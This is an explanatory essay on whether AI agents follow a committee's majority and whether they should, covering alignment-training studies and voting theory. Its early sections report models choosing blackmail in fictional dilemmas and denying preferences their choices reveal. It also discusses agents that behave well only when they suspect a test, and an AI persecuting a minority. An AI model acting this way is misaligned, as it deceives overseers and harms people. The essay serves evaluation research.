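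Changing the type of question can matter more than rephrasing it. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Trained models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Laddha and colleagues found that putting two conflicting instructions in separate messages instead of the same one could change which instruction a model followed. The other two studies didn't repeat Mazeika and colleagues' measurements, so they don't refute them, but they are a reason to test an agent in the setting where it will work.

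### Whether trained values carry over

Training could make an agent defer to the majority in familiar cases but not in new ones. Kutasov and colleagues studied this problem with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas, but the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3 percent.

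Examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI gave careful advice worked better. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this material reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the constitution doesn't mention such scenarios directly. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

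Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether models had only memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail less, which suggests that they had absorbed some of it. But even Claude Opus 4.5 still answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. A model can evidently represent a set of values accurately without fully reporting them as its own.

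Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible, since Chen and colleagues selected the most successful methods for problems that are already easy to measure, and Kutasov and colleagues also found that many plausible methods fail.

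A model can generalise well without deferring to the majority. Blackmail is wrong whatever a committee thinks, so a model that has learned a firm aversion to it will do well in all these tests. But a model that has learned an equally firm preference for A will still act on it in situations where the majority wants B.

### A direct test

The most direct test is to change the majority's stated view, leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent's behaviour follows. The three designs make different predictions for an agent that has been doing A:

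| What the agent learns | Own preference for A | Beliefs about the group | Bound by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable poll shows a majority for B, but there has been no new vote | A | B | A |
| A valid vote goes to B | A, unless it fears replacement | B, unless it doubts the vote | B |
| A different committee prefers B | A | A | A |

The last row catches a model that does B merely because someone mentioned it favourably.

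For each of many questions, the developer would decide at random whether to tell the agent that the majority wants A or B, and then calculate

$$P(\text{does B} \mid \text{told B}) - P(\text{does B} \mid \text{told A}).$$

An agent that always follows the reported majority scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. Because the reports are random, the developer doesn't need to know in advance what the agent prefers. Scoring the agent's predictions of the next vote in the same way shows whether it understood the reports. If an agent scores 0.9 on predictions and 0.5 on actions, it often predicts the majority's choice correctly but does something else. Some of the questions should be ones on which the agent showed a strong preference beforehand, since following the majority is easy when the agent is indifferent.

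An agent that recognises the test may follow the majority only while it thinks someone is watching. The developer can make this less likely by placing the news in ordinary messages and meeting notes, and can use tools like Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' to look for signs that the agent suspects a test. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the result will still depend on assuming the agent reasons roughly sensibly.

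The same idea can improve training. If the majority's position never changes in the training data, an agent can do well by learning that position instead of learning to follow the majority. A developer could train one copy of a model on committees with fixed majorities and another on committees whose majorities often reverse, then test both on topics neither has seen. If only the second copy follows new majorities, it probably learned to do so from the reversals.

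## The case for and against letting the majority decide

Whether an agent should follow the majority is a separate question from whether it does. Defenders of majority rule argue that a vote treats people equally, that people are more likely to accept the result, and that large groups are often right. The objections concern how much the people on the losing side lose, how often they lose, and whether anything besides the vote protects them.

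### Equal say and public acceptance

The argument from equality is that a fair procedure should give principals of equal standing the same influence. Majority rule does this. By May's theorem, it is also the only such rule for two options that treats the options alike and ensures that a voter's switch to an option breaks a tie in its favor and never hurts it. A committee of equals should therefore have its agent follow the majority.

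The obvious alternative to majority rule is a lottery, in which the agent draws a member at random and does what that member wants. This also gives everyone the same influence, and May's theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. In a three-to-two dispute, majority rule overrules two people, while the lottery overrules 2.4 on average. But that advantage serves the aim of satisfying as many people as possible, which is different from equality. If the same three members outvote the same two every week, the lottery may look fairer.

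The argument from public acceptance is more practical. An AI system that affects many people needs them to accept some decisions they dislike, and they will do so if they think the procedure was fair. Conitzer and colleagues expect that combining the views of a broader group will make a system fairer and win it wider support. Their prediction is plausible, but they offer no experiment to test it.

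Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the standards an AI system follows should be justified to each person they affect, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A majority vote can be such a ground for someone who had a real chance of winning and can live with the result. It is much weaker for someone who always loses or never had a vote. It is also weaker if the system only predicted the votes, because the losers can doubt the prediction as well as dislike the result.

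### When majorities are right

Condorcet's jury theorem supports majorities for a different reason: they can be more accurate than their members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number of members, $n$, vote on it, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

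Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ members are right, and the sum covers every case in which a majority is right. If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as the group grows, because the share of correct votes settles close to $p$. With $p = 0.6$, the majority is right 68 percent of the time in a group of five and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101. With $p = 0.4$, the effect reverses, and the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

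Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that even a secret ballot doesn't secure it, because voters share evidence, ideas and working conditions. Suppose the shared evidence is helpful on three quarters of questions, where each voter is right 70 percent of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 30 percent of the time. Each voter is then right 60 percent of the time overall. But the majority of a large group will almost always be right when the evidence is helpful and wrong when it is misleading, so its accuracy stays near 75 percent however many more people join.

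An AI that everyone consults can have the same effect. Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and each member copies its answer half the time and otherwise judges alone, with 60 percent accuracy.

| Number of members | Majority is right if all judge alone | Majority is right if each copies the AI half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 68% | 79% |
| 25 | 85% | 80% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

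Copying the AI makes every individual more accurate, and it makes the committee of five more accurate too. But it makes the group of 101 less accurate, because its majority is now right only when the AI is right.

Jury theorists call such an influence an opinion leader. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives a limit on copying below which a large group will still almost certainly be right, however inaccurate the leader. Let $\Delta$ be the members' lead for the correct answer when they judge alone. The chance of copying has to stay below

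$$\frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}.$$

Members who are right 60 percent of the time and wrong 40 percent have a $\Delta$ of 0.2, so the limit on the copying chance is one sixth. When the AI is wrong, a member who copies it one time in six is right with probability $\tfrac56 \times 0.6 = 0.5$, and the majority loses its advantage. Karge shows that if the AI is as accurate as the members, the correlation between two members' votes equals the square of the copying chance. At one sixth, that correlation is about 0.03, which is enough to lose the guarantee but so small that few groups would notice it.

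Consulting different AI systems may help less than people expect. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites evidence that language models often give the same wrong answer. Three advisers that are each right 80 percent of the time will all be wrong less than 1 percent of the time if they err independently, but 20 percent of the time if they always make the same mistakes, and their agreement will look just as convincing.

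Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, suggest a partial check for shared errors. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers will disagree with it 61 percent of the time. Advisers who agree much more often than this may be making the same errors, although easy questions would also increase agreement.

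A majority is also more likely to be right when it wins by more votes. In another of Sasahara and colleagues' examples, 14 independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 94 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when they split eight to six. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, only the lead in votes matters, not the number of voters. A one-vote win is therefore no better evidence than a single member's opinion. If members are each right 60 percent of the time, a three-to-two result is right 60 percent of the time, and so is a result of 51 to 50. The theorem thus offers the least support to narrow majorities, which most need defending.

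The theorem can even give a reason not to defer to the majority. A member who is right 90 percent of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60 percent of the time, which is right only 79 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher David Estlund's reply that nobody can identify the more competent people beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by them. The reply also applies to an AI agent that thinks it knows better than its committee. The agent can share its evidence before the vote, but it then risks becoming the opinion leader whose mistakes everybody repeats.

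The theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the members vote. Whether a piece of software is secure has such an answer, but whether the office should be near three members' homes or the other two's doesn't if everyone simply wants a short journey. Defining the correct answer as whatever most members prefer would make the majority right by definition, and the theorem would add nothing. It becomes useful again if the committee first agrees on a standard, such as the shortest total travel time, and then votes on which office meets it.

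### Losing a lot and losing every time

When interests conflict, a vote doesn't measure how much each side has at stake. Three members of a group who mildly prefer to meet on Friday evenings can outvote two who would have to give up seeing their children.

The usual reply is that nobody knows how to measure strength of feeling. Votes reveal little about it, which is why Gölz and colleagues found that some loss of welfare is unavoidable. People who are asked how strongly they feel can exaggerate. Even perfect information would leave the problem of comparing one person's scale with another's. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) shows a flaw in one respectable solution, which is to rescale everyone's utilities so that they vary equally across the options and then add them up. Under this method, someone who wants exactly one outcome and finds all the others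 equally worthless gains enormous influence.

With a million options, Bob's utility is 1 for his favourite and 0 for the other 999,999, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.001. Rescaling his utilities so that the standard deviation is 1 puts his favourite about 1,000 points above everything else. Someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2 points. Bob can therefore outvote nearly 500 such people who all dislike what he wants, and with enough options he could outvote billions. Majority rule ignores how strongly people feel, but this also means that Bob gains no extra influence by being a fanatic.

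The second objection is that the same people can lose repeatedly. Majority rule treats people well over time if the sides keep changing. If all five members vote on each question as though tossing a coin, each will be on the winning side 69 percent of the time. If three members instead agree on everything and the other two always oppose them, the three win every vote. The two have an equal say each time, but their votes never change the result.

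A defender of majority rule can answer that the two may bargain, supporting the three on a close vote in exchange for help on something that matters more to the two. But a bloc of three that agrees on everything doesn't need their votes, so the two have nothing to offer in exchange.

### The solid majority

Human majorities could do much worse than this to minorities, and often they don't, partly because it would be dangerous. Cederborg argues that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the danger. The argument concerns a powerful AI that acts on what billions of people would want after reflection, and it runs as follows:

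1. A majority of 51 percent agrees about everything. Its members think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible.
2. The AI follows a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner.
3. The option the 51 percent rank first beats every other option, so it is the Condorcet winner.
4. The AI therefore hurts the 49 percent as much as possible, however weakly the majority wants this and however strongly the minority objects.

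The same voters would behave differently in ordinary politics. Suppose each member of the majority values the persecution at 1 but expects to lose 20 in the civil war that would follow, so they vote against it. If an AI can carry it out with no risk of resistance, the expected loss falls to zero and they vote for it, even though they are no crueller than before. The Condorcet criterion was designed for electing people to offices with limited powers, and its good record in those elections is not evidence that it would be safe for directing such an AI.

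The first premise is fragile when the majority is narrow. If just over 2 percent of the bloc finds the persecution repugnant and votes against it, support drops below half. A bloc of 60 percent would lose its majority only if one member in six dissented. But a minority whose safety depends on a few dissenters in the other camp isn't very safe, and the argument still applies to any larger majority that votes together.

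Commenters mostly didn't dispute this reasoning but questioned whether it matters. Seth Herd doubted that anyone would give the first very capable AI such a goal, since an AI that follows instructions is easier to build and developers would prefer one that serves their own aims. Cederborg answered that people could use an obedient AI to build one that follows humanity as a whole, perhaps in a hurry, so its flaws are worth finding now. Another commenter argued that combining thousands of people's values requires value judgments about how to settle their disagreements, so an AI meant to follow society would really follow its designer. That is another reason to distrust such a project, but it doesn't protect the 49 percent.

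The objection is weaker for the committee's agent, because the committee's members still have to reckon with the law, their employer and the limits set by the agent's developer. The objection gets stronger as an agent becomes able to act without anyone's cooperation.

Cederborg also argues more generally that no design can both do what a group wants and give each person real influence over what the AI wants for that person. In the example, Dave cracks his knuckles and likes being someone who does. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer enjoys it. Cederborg assumes that the AI can do this without side effects and that nobody has any view about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives each person real influence will leave him alone. In real life many people do value autonomy, and a majority might vote to protect Dave,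 but he would be safe only for as long as they went on valuing it.

### Agreed norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the mistake comes earlier, in treating preferences as the target. They argue that what people say they prefer is only evidence of what matters, and that it can be misleading. Most users may say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, though many of them might say no if asked whether it should. And if most annotators don't notice some form of discrimination, they will train the model to repeat it. A better voting rule wouldn't help in either case, because people were asked the wrong question.

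One proposed alternative to adding up preferences is for AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected negotiate and agree on. A self-driving car should keep to the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Its proponents give three reasons why this approach suits AI better. People who disagree about how to rank every outcome can often agree on a few rules. A system can learn to respect a limited set of constraints more easily than it can infer and optimise everybody's wishes. Developers with interests of their own are more likely to accept shared limits than to build an AI that serves all of humanity impartially.

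Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer two answers to the problem of people who can't agree. A system can follow norms people would hypothetically agree on, and where its actions barely affect others, each side can run its own system. The first answer requires predicting an agreement that never took place, which is no easier than predicting a vote. The second fails when everyone must share one decision, such as the committee's choice of office. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that disagreement is most dangerous when systems seriously affect others, and in those cases they hope for negotiation over minimal safety standards.

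Norms can also limit the options that people vote on. A norm against reading private messages rules out some of the committee's plans, but the members still have to choose among the many that remain. The argument for norms is persuasive about what should limit a majority, but less so about what should replace it.

### What it costs to restrain a majority

The simplest restraint is a supermajority rule. Requiring two thirds of the votes would stop a 51 percent majority from getting its way, but it can also block correct proposals. If 101 members vote independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, a correct proposal gets the necessary 68 votes only about 8 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent under simple majority rule. Wrong proposals almost never pass, so the higher threshold makes sense for a decision like deleting a database, but not for routine work. It also doesn't protect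 a minority of 30 percent, because the other 70 percent can meet it. When neither side reaches two thirds, the existing arrangement continues, so whoever made that arrangement in effect decides. If the arrangement harms the minority, the threshold makes it harder to change.

Protected rights work against majorities of any size because they rule out some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, for example, that copyright holders could veto the copying of their work even if most users want it. On questions of harm, they suggest giving extra weight to the people most affected, who also tend to know most about it. A right lets its holder decide, but somebody still has to choose which rights to protect and define what each one covers. For a commercial agent, this will often be the developer. The list of rights will also miss harms that nobody foresaw, and Cederborg warns that a clever AI whose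 goal is to hurt someone will be good at getting around its constraints.

Rights can even block something that everyone wants, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Suppose a training course has one place, and Ana and Ben each have the right to decide whether to go. Ana thinks the course is harmful, so she would most like nobody to go, but she would rather go herself than expose Ben to it. Ben most wants Ana to go, then himself, then nobody. Ana uses her right to stay away and Ben uses his to attend, although both would have preferred Ana to go.

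Unanimity gives every person a veto. A researcher known as Davidad proposed letting an AI take only actions that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a superintelligent AI. One of Cederborg's commenters defended the idea with a story about nine heretics and a fanatic who dislikes seeing them get cake. Each person starts with one cake, and a machine can make 20 more. If the fanatic gets 11 of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, everybody gains, because the fanatic's extra cakes outweigh the annoyance of seeing the heretics get theirs.

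Cederborg replied that no offer would win some people over, such as someone who thinks any powerful AI that fails to punish heretics is evil, and that a world run by an evil AI is worse than a world without one. One such person and one heretic who objects to punishment are enough to rule out every action. The commenter eventually agreed that this was correct for Davidad's proposal, but suggested changing the starting point for the comparison and then ignoring preferences that simply reverse someone else's. Cederborg answered with the example of two people who each want the same ancient stones used to rebuild a different temple. Neither wishes anyone ill, but they can't both be satisfied.

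The size of a group alone can make unanimity hard to reach. If each person independently has a 99.9 percent chance of accepting a proposal, a group of 1,000 will accept it unanimously 37 percent of the time, and a group of 10,000 about once in 22,000 attempts. When a proposal fails, the default stands, so choosing the default effectively decides the outcome. A committee of five can require unanimity for a few serious matters, provided that no member is known for holding out.

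Proportional influence gives minorities a share of the decisions instead of a veto. Suppose a bloc of 60 percent and a bloc of 40 percent disagree about 100 questions. Under majority rule, the larger bloc wins all of them. If the agent follows a randomly chosen member each time, the smaller bloc wins about 40, but the average person gets their way about 52 times instead of 60. The smaller bloc could do better by choosing which 40 to win. If its members care three times as much about those questions as the larger bloc does, letting them decide those questions raises total satisfaction.

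Random choice may do little harm in practice, since Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss of welfare in the data they tested. For questions that can have several answers, Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting rules that pick a small set of answers to represent what different voters want. A chatbot could give these answers as a list, which would suit a question about politics but not the choice of an office.

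Sharing decisions becomes dangerous when someone wants to use their share to hurt others. Cederborg examines a version of Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that follows what humanity would want on reflection. In this version, delegates bargain on the assumption that chance will settle the vote. A 51 percent majority with a mild wish to persecute the rest would drop it rather than risk losing the draw. But delegates who want to do more harm gain more bargaining power. In a committee of five, a member who would inflict a loss of 10 on each of the others has a one-in-five chance of doing so, so each of them would give up as much as 2 to prevent it. If the loss were 100, they would each give up as much as 20. Proportional influence therefore needs protected rights beside it, despite the drawbacks of such rights.

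Training for the worst-off group goes further in the minority's favour. The developer maximises the score of whichever group does worst, rather than the average score. Suppose one style of answer scores 8 with 80 percent of users and 2 with the rest, while another scores 5 with everybody. The first has the higher average, 6.8 to 5, but this method picks the second. Each person in the majority loses 3 points so that each person in the minority can gain 3, though the majority is four times as large.

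Current models can apply this principle when they are given the scores, as Du's experiment with pairs of users showed. Training is harder because the developer has to estimate each group's scores. If a small group supplies 25 comparisons and a large one 2,500, the random error in the small group's average is about ten times as large, and the model may end up fitting this error instead of the group's actual preferences. The method also gives people a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are. It gives power to the worst-off group and, if every person counts as a group, lets the unhappiest user decide everything. Whoever defines the groups also gains power, since dividing users by country may protect different people than dividing them by age.

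Each of these restraints also needs protection from the majority it restrains. If three members can vote to abolish the two-thirds rule, they can then pass whatever they like. The committee can require two thirds to change the rule as well, but its members will then be bound by it even if most of them come to think it was a mistake. Or it can put the rule in settings that only the developer can alter, but then the members can't remove it even if all five agree.
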